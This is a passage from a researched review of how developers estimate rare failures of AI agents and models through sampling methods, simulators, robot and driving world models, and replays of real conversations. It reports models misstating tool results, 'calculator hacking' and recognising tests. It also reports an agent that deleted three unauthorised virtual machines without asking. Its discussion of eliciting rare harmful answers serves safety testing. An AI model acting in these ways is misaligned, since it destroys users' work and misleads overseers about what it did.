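Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The leading extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the model's internal activity, was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method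 ranked first depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A safety tester might prefer the extrapolation method, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger.

The reference values are uncertain too. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce the token only about four times, so the reference value has a relative standard error of about 48%.

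In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of failure, in which the input stays the same and the output varies. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most probable response. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

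To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, then reweighted the unsafe version's answers. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, but the 10,000 plain samples they used for comparison are too few to check figures that small.

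The chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", its chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

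Yang and colleagues retrained the model itself to fail more often. They tested their method on more than 300 harmless events, mostly the appearance of a chosen token, whose probabilities they could calculate reliably down to one in a billion. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 samples where plain sampling would have needed 92 million. Including retraining, it used about 950 times less computing. The accuracy target was loose, requiring only that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For a fairly common event, with a probability of about one in 390, retraining made the method use 59 times more computing than plain sampling.

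The retraining needs a signal that leads the model towards failure. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability that it issues a delete command. A signal that is too narrow can leave out whole groups of violations and make the estimate too low. For example, a signal based on delete commands could miss an agent that destroys files by overwriting them. A signal that is too broad is a smaller problem, because it only wastes some runs on harmless commands.

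These methods would be difficult to apply to a real agent, because it may write thousands of tokens in a run. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original and altered models differ by 1% in the same direction at every token, the weight after 1,000 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) proposes averaging over the different reasoning steps and tool calls that lead to the same result, as a partial remedy. A run in which the agent writes an ordinary command after an odd chain of thought would then not get a misleadingly small weight.

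Altering a model also requires access to its weights, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The developer of the cloud agent could still use importance sampling on the scenarios, which only requires control of the simulator.

### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, mentioned earlier, also saves runs. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the highest among far more queries.

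The forecast relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. A query with elicitation probability q has a score of −ln(−ln q). For many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst 1% of the cloud agent's scenarios have a violation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the worst 0.1% at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under this rule it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of scenarios grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 scenarios should have a violation probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or one in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 2,400.

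Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of their misuse tests measured the probability that a Claude model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous chemical or biological information, calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

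They also tried a more realistic measure, in which they sampled many full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but this experiment was smaller and included only substances for which none of 100 queries produced the information in half or more of the answers.

Angell and colleagues later tried to predict worst-case risk from their own estimates. They generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries as a test set, and predicted the worst cases in the rest. The predictions were accurate, but they were fairly easy to make. The remaining queries were little more than twice as numerous as those in the test set, and because they divided the paraphrases at random, most of the original requests would have had versions in both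 sets.

The forecasts don't account for changes in the kind of query, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model. The largest simulated deployment was also small enough to test directly. Extrapolating to a billion queries goes much further, and no results yet support it.

### Errors in the simulator remain

Importance sampling and splitting measure p in the simulator with fewer runs. They don't make the simulator more accurate, and the simulator's errors matter more when the claim is stricter. Suppose the real servers have a fault, absent from the simulator, that causes a violation once in 100,000 tasks. This hardly affects a claim that p is below one in 1,000. But if the developer uses importance sampling to support a claim that p is below one in a million, the real rate is at least ten times the claimed limit.

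The weights also depend on how often rare conditions occur in real use, which the developer may not know. The company gives the cloud agent about 36,000 tasks a year. A condition that arises once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 30% chance of appearing in a year's log, so the developer would have to guess its probability. If the guess is ten times too low, that condition's contribution to the estimate will also be ten times too low.

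Simulators often represent rare conditions worst, because there is little data on them. Project Bluebird's digital twin, for example, leaves out emergency flights. A search for failures in such conditions may therefore find faults in the simulator instead of the agent. A developer can catch these by repeating each violation with real backup software or on spare servers and discarding any that do not recur. There is no equivalent check for violations that the simulator cannot produce, since the search will never find them.

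## How often does a pass in simulation fail on physical devices?

To find failures that a simulator cannot produce, researchers have to run the same scenarios on the real system, as they have done with lamps, robot arms and cars. In a detailed comparison of simulated and real smart-home devices, the share of simulated passes that failed on the real devices ranged from none to all, depending on what the test checked and when it checked.

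### Why real devices behave differently

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) divide the simulation gap into many smaller gaps. The main ones, with invented examples, are:

| Source | What simulators often do | What can happen in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add simple random errors to each reading | A depth camera gets no reading from a glass door, and the robot drives into it |
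| Lighting | Simplify light and surfaces | Low sun flares in the lens and hides a pedestrian |
| Contact and friction | Treat contact as a few points with simple friction | A cup slips out of a gripper that held it in simulation |
| Delays | Let motors respond instantly | A car starts braking late and stops past the line |
| Wear and power | Keep every part as new and the voltage steady | A robot with an old battery lacks the force to catch its balance |
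| Other people | Move them along fixed paths or give them simple reactions | A pedestrian turns back halfway across the road |
| Missing states | Leave out lost messages and emergency stops | The network drops out and the robot halts in a doorway, a situation it never met in testing |

A digital twin's regular updates can narrow some of these gaps.

The gaps also widen during a run. If a robot's hand arrives a centimetre off and nudges a cup, the robot then faces a scene that never occurred in the simulator. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about every kind of gap, and adds that the simulator's test for success can be wrong. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

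Aljalbout and colleagues also define a performance gap as the difference between an agent's average score in simulation and in reality. An average can hide false clearances. Suppose an agent attempts 100 scenarios and passes 80 in both settings, fails 10 only in simulation and fails 10 only in reality. The pass rate is 90% in both, so the performance gap is zero, but 10 of the 90 simulated passes are false clearances.

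### The same commands in a simulator and a home

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, therefore compare results one scenario at a time. They use two measures. Verdict fidelity is the probability that the simulator and the real system give the same result:

VF = P(simulated result = real result).

False clearance risk is the probability that a scenario fails in reality, given that it passed in simulation:

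FCR = P(real failure | simulated pass).

In the example of 100 scenarios, verdict fidelity is 80% and false clearance risk is 10/90, or 11%. False clearance risk matters more for a decision to deploy, because verdict fidelity counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed failure. Both calculations exclude trials with missing or unreliable evidence, but the report has to state how many there were, so testers can't improve their results by quietly dropping difficult trials.

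The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London, ran matched scenarios in SimuHome, a simulator for smart-home agents, and in a real home, where they used a camera to monitor the lamps. Before each session, they tested whether the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. They discarded two early sessions in which daylight made this impossible.

All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. The real results depended on the question:

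| What the test checked | Real failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change in place when the command returned as complete? | 240 | 100% |
| Did the software report the new state at a chosen moment? | 20 | 8.3% |
| Did the camera see the new state at a chosen moment? | 42 | 17.5% |
| Was the lamp in the right state once it had settled? | 0 | 0% |

All 42 failures that the camera recorded lasted less than a second. They occurred only when a lamp was switching off, at checks made up to a quarter of a second after the command. In an earlier pilot with a check after 0.1 seconds, the camera showed the lamp still lit in all five trials, while the software usually reported that it was off. The 17.5% figure therefore depends on the mix of delays that the team chose and is not a general failure rate for smart lamps. A test with only long delays would have given zero.

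Zhan and colleagues used lamps because a lamp that goes out a fraction of a second late is harmless. Timing matters more when an agent checks a device once and acts on the reported state. A space heater on a smart plug may have no sensor to confirm that it is off, so the agent can rely only on that report.

Reports can also be wrong for much longer. When someone switched on a television without using the home's software, the software kept showing it as off, for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases that the team could time well. An agent told to switch everything off before the family leaves could skip that television. A door sensor with a different fault recorded 85 changes when the door had opened and closed only 20 times.

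The cloud agent would face the same problem if its backup service reported success before it had finished writing the data.

In most of these trials, the commands followed a fixed plan. When a language-model agent chose the actions, the pattern was similar, with 12 failures on camera in 32 trials and none after settling. A second agent did something other than the scenario required, or did nothing, in 9 of 32 trials, so its simulated and real runs were not comparable. A developer who wants to measure false clearances this way therefore has to check first that the agent does the same thing in simulation and on the physical device.

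### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false clearances. They sorted simulated passes into classes, for example by what the test checked and whether the device was switching on or off. If k of the n passes in a class had failed on real devices, they estimated the risk for that class as

r = (k + ½) / (n + 1).

The added numbers keep the estimate above zero when a class has no failures yet. With no failures in 30 trials, r is 1.6%.

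They fixed these estimates and applied them to a case they had not measured on real devices, a door sensor that triggers a lamp. Here, the passes came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. Over eleven sessions with 132 trials, the estimates always beat a simpler forecast that ignored what the test was checking.

Eleven wins out of eleven is weaker evidence than it appears. Eight of the sessions took place on one day, and six of those produced the same twelve results, so those six are closer to one session repeated than to six separate ones. A plain lookup table of how fast each device responds also beat the estimates in seven of those eight sessions. In a stable home, measuring the devices seems to work better than using a general risk profile. The researchers suggest the profile may be more useful when conditions change, but they have not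 shown this.

Adding a second simulator did not help. Zhan and colleagues compared both simulators with 160 of the stored real trials, and the two agreed whenever both gave a result. The second simulator's clock moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not give a result for the 40 trials with a check after 0.05 seconds. Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the false clearance risk on camera from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it excluded those 40 trials. Both simulators make a lamp change instantly, so both miss failures that occur because a real lamp takes time to change.

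The team also repeated the lamp test in an office and a second home and found no false clearances in a total of 200 trials. The control software at both sites changes a device's reported state only after the device confirms the change, which removes one cause of false reports. But neither camera could time events shorter than a second, so the team could not repeat the check that had found the 42 failures.

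All this evidence comes from three buildings and a few harmless devices. The 240 trials without a failure after settling would give an upper confidence bound of 1.2% on the failure rate if they were independent, but they repeat a few commands on two lamps in one home. They are weak evidence of how often a simulated pass would fail in other homes, and no evidence of how often it would fail with locks or ovens.

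### Robots: good rankings and wrong rates

Robotics researchers usually ask whether simulator results show which of several robot control programs, called policies, is best. Many now test policies in a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy selects its next action based on the predicted images, and the world model then predicts the result. Researchers then don't have to build every simulated object by hand, but the model's predictions can be wrong.

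In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo to evaluate robot policies. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot and checked the simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. For the best policy, it also predicted which changes to the scene would lower its success rate most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

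They also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour by editing hazards into the images. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both failures on a real robot, using props. Like other searches for failures, this one doesn't measure how often they happen. The simulator also had obvious flaws, such as objects appearing from nowhere, and each test lasted only eight seconds.

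Other studies also show that simulation can preserve the ranking of policies while getting their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation reconstructed from a real scene preserved the comparison between policies but gave success rates 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared a world model with a conventional simulator and found a rank correlation of 0.937, where 1 means an identical order. The average error in the success rate was 7.08 points, but overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall bias of 0.42 points.

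Ranking accuracy and rate accuracy can separate because a correlation ignores errors that affect every policy in the same way. If r is a policy's real failure rate and the simulator reports

a + b · r, with b above zero,

the ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, whatever a and b are. Suppose three agents really violate their safety envelopes in 1%, 2% and 4% of tasks, and a simulator reports 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. A developer who wants the safest agent will choose correctly. A developer who accepts any agent with a violation rate below 0.5% will approve all three, although none of them qualifies.

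Some simulators get close to the real rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), success rates in a world model differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points over 90 matched sessions. That is accurate enough to choose between a robot that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 80%. But the average error is about 24 times the 0.1% bound that the cloud agent's developer wants to claim, so even a simulator this good could not support that bound by itself.

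Simulation also does not always rank policies in the same order as real-world tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies in three conventional simulators and in 1,115 real trials, and found average rank correlations of 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. The results also depended on what the testers changed. One simulator ranked the policies perfectly when the testers varied the wording of the instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they varied the lighting and image quality.

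With so few policies, even a fairly high correlation can be luck. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the true order, so a random ranking would do that well about 12% of the time. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also used five policies and reports a Kendall's tau of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator put two of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

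### Why world models miss failures

World models learn mostly from recordings of robots succeeding, which makes them poor at predicting failure. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two such models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies, so good and bad policies looked more alike than they were.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether a world model could predict failures on a real robot arm. They altered action sequences that had moved a cup successfully, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the cup too soon, then ran them on the arm to confirm which ones failed. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the model predicted an outcome that looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed sequences. Training on the altered sequences reduced this to 10 of 30.

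In a related experiment in simulation, the repair also increased wrong predictions of failure, from 31% to 38% of successful sequences. A model that rarely predicts success for failed sequences may still be unable to tell success from failure. On one set of tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of the failed sequences, but also predicted failure for more than 99% of the successful ones.

For safety testing, the conditions in which a robot starts to fail matter more than its average success rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable in a conventional simulator, then checked whether seven world models showed the same drop. In 95.2% of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the success rate in the conventional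 simulator from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

The world models were also inaccurate about why policies failed. Their estimates of how often a policy chose the wrong goal, or chose the right one but carried it out badly, were off by 15.9 to 33.5 points on average. A developer relying on them might retrain a robot's planning when the problem is a weak grip. These figures compare the world models with another simulator, so they don't include any gap between that simulator and a real robot.

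Google DeepMind's simulator underestimated success, while the ones in *GroundedDream* overestimated it. A developer therefore needs real trials to find out whether a world model errs on the safe side.

### Driving simulators built on world models

Engineers have established procedures for validating conventional driving simulators, whose equations they can check against measurements. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that these procedures do not carry over directly to a world model, which invents futures that nobody has recorded. They propose five levels of evidence:

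- **L0:** The generated video looks realistic.
- **L1:** The simulated world responds to the car's actions.
- **L2:** The developer states the conditions and length of time for which the responses are valid, and the simulator refuses to judge anything else.
- **L3:** Testers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the car.
- **L4:** Results in simulation correlate with results on the road.

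They applied parts of the first three levels to two public world models, Vista and Epona. Vista's videos scored better on visual realism, but Epona followed commands better. When the models were told to perform one of eight manoeuvres, such as a left turn, Epona's video showed the right one 54% of the time and Vista's 33%. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Errors also build up over time. The average distance between the commanded path and the generated one stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. An emergency stop from motorway speed takes about four seconds, so neither model would stay reliable for a whole stop. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Oefinger and colleagues did not compare either model's test results with real driving.

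Some newer studies do include real data. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), researchers passed real camera images through their simulation and gave both versions to the same driving program. The program's planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of images. This is good evidence that the images are realistic enough. But the program makes a new plan about every half second, so if the other 1% were spread evenly, roughly one decision a minute would differ. The comparison also doesn't test whether the simulated traffic reacts correctly to the car.

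*Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real road, in the widely used simulator CARLA, and in a simulation with images reconstructed from real scenes. The car's path matched its real path more closely in the reconstructed scenes than in ordinary CARLA, but each setting had only three runs.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares simulated results with road tests for six versions of the carmaker Xiaomi's driving software. It reports that the simulator and the road tests ranked the versions in the same order for dangerous lane changes and for braking too late. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score in one test goes with fewer incidents in the other. The comparison does not include the incident rates.

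Xiaomi also trained a driving policy in its world model and reports a collision rate of 0.4% over 1,000 test scenes, compared with 1.2% for the best existing policy. The test scenes were new, but they ran in the same world model used for training, so part of the improvement may come from the policy exploiting that model's errors.

Xiaomi's correlations are the kind of evidence Oefinger and colleagues require for their highest level. Such evidence is still too weak to support a claim about how often a car will crash, because a simulator's results can correlate perfectly with road results even if its crash rate is a tenth of the real one. Zhan and colleagues present their smart-home test as a working version of the same level. Their measure, false clearance risk, is stricter because it counts the individual passes in simulation that fail in reality. They have applied the test only to conventional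 simulators so far.

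## How well does simulated use predict a language model's behaviour after release?

After releasing a language model, a developer can check its forecast of the model's behaviour against hundreds of thousands of real conversations. This is far more evidence than researchers can collect with lamps or robot arms. OpenAI has done this check for several models. It predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, but got some of the rates badly wrong.

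### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which gives a new model old conversations to continue. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent messages from users. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the reply instead.
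3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, then have another language model grade the replies. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The logs supply the operational profile, so testers don't have to guess what users will ask. Models also recognise these conversations as tests far less often than they recognise ordinary safety tests. The cloud agent's developer could likewise replay last year's maintenance requests before each update.

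Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, the researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for two earlier releases are weaker evidence because they were retrospective.

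### Large changes and wrong rates

Across the three releases, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 15 of 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 10 or 22.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the rates run from below one to several hundred in 100,000, so forecasts can correlate well just by separating common behaviours from rare ones.

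OpenAI's older method tests each model on "challenging prompts", which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 changes in rate over the three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted seven. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

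Three of the older method's six errors on large changes concerned extremist content. It had detected no such failures in any release, so it could not predict a change in their rate. This weakness matters because the true rate rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. On the other ten large changes, however, the simulation was right only slightly more often, nine times to the older method's seven.

An even simpler forecast assumes that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Deployment simulation had no overall advantage over this forecast for GPT-5.4. To compare them, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how probable it made the real outcome, K flagged replies out of N:

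score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate with previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
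| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false statements about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that the model would fabricate facts less than half as often as before, and the rate rose instead. These two results nearly cancelled out in the average score, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

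In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the simple forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the simple forecast assumes no change and so is wrong by at least that factor for all 11. The developer also doesn't know before the release which behaviours will change that much. The results so far support using the simulation to flag possible changes for the developer to investigate, but not to measure how often a behaviour will occur.

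There is less evidence that simulated use can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that a search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. But this is only one behaviour, it is fairly common, and they already knew about it when they searched. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. They conclude that none occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that their search finds anything that appears at least ten times.

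### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its rate of misbehaviour in replayed GPT-5.2 conversations, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

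r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left-hand bracket changes only the conversations. The right-hand bracket keeps the conversations the same and compares the simulation with reality.

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of the new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 36. The change in conversations made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2, and the simulated environment made it too low by a factor of 3, which multiply to 3.6. The two errors can also partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too low and the other makes it too high.

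The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this.

A developer can measure the environment error before a release, because the check needs only the old model and its own past conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in July, gives the results of running GPT-5.5 on replays of its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Several errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance.

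The improvements changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so an error that changes both results by the same factor cancels out. As with the robot simulators, this comparison can show that an update has made an agent worse, but not that the agent's violation probability is below 0.1%.

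Changes in the conversations still matter. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

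### Coding agents and imitated tools

A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back to the user. The result of each call depends on the state of files, servers and network services at the time. A developer can rarely recreate all of that state, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the leak or deletion that the test is meant to predict.

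Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu does. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model received four kinds of help:

- **The original record.** If the new agent issues the same command as the old one, it can get the same result, including any temporary failure.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The imitating model can run commands on this copy in a container and return the real output.
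- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This contains examples of what each tool normally returns.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The imitating model can look things up but can't change them.

To measure realism, a language model acting as judge compared two versions of the same piece of work, one real and one simulated, and chose which it rated as real. It chose the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model had no extra help, and in 49.5% when that model had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give about 50%.

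A perfect score on this test would not show that the simulated violation rate is right. Suppose real traces contain a violation once in 1,000 tasks, while simulated traces never do but are otherwise identical. A perfect judge could tell the two apart only when the real trace contained a violation, and would have to guess in the other 999 pairs. The simulated trace would pass for real in 49.95% of pairs, close to the 50% expected if the traces were indistinguishable.

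The original record is also less useful when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is likely when it commits a new kind of violation. If an updated cloud agent deletes a folder that the old version never opened, the record doesn't show what would have happened next.

A low score doesn't prove that the tools were unrealistic either, because the judge may notice that a different model wrote the trace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated traces passed for real 47.5% of the time. For GPT-5.6 the figure was 42%, but OpenAI had also switched to a newer judge model.

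Comparing the rates of misbehaviour directly is more informative. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, predicted that severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

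In one real case from that monitoring, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that would have broken the cloud agent's second rule, which is to change only the servers that the task names. A user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

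OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a later comparison, between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with each model and found severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Astra also showed signs of recognising a test more often. If the tasks were independent and the grader made no mistakes, the upper confidence bound on Astra's rate of severe misbehaviour would be about 0.08%. But this rate comes from simulated runs of tasks set by OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI does not treat it as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

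### What a replay can miss

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Yet it would occur about once a day in a service that handles 10 million conversations a day. OpenAI does not expect the method, as used so far, to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviours, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling.

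Even a very large sample contains only what people asked of the old model. If the cloud agent's new version can manage access rights for the first time, last year's requests will hardly test the rule against widening those rights. Logs also leave out some current uses. The ChatGPT forecasts, for example, exclude conversations with attached files, business accounts, and traffic through the programming interface that other companies use to build their own agents.

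The grader is another source of error, and comparing forecasts with real use may not reveal its mistakes, because the same grader scores both. If the grader misses half of all violations, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 can match a measured rate of 10 when the true rate is 20. The grader can also flag violations that didn't happen. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations made some replies look like fabrications.

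For coding agents, OpenAI tested its grader on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as severe. The grader rated these as severe 97.6% of the time, and 63 borderline cases as severe 69% of the time. To see how it would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the grading instructions. The grader still flagged something wrong in most severe cases, but rated fewer than half of them as severe. Since human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated as severe, they could miss a new kind of violation.

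Grading dishonesty also depends on the model's written reasoning, which may show that the model is making something up. If future models write down less of their reasoning, graders will have less evidence.

Independent testers can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers gathered it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

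Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. WildChat therefore seems good enough for a rough outside check of a chatbot. It may suit other companies' models less well, because all its conversations were with ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues also did not test whether a public collection could stand in for the work of agents.

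### Simulated users are too easy to work with

A replay of a real conversation stops after one reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model and may make no sense after the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts for ChatGPT. This may not hold for an agent that has to ask questions before it acts, and testing such an agent over a whole conversation requires people or simulated users.

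In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

The simulated customers were more cooperative than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people gave less information and complained more when something went wrong.

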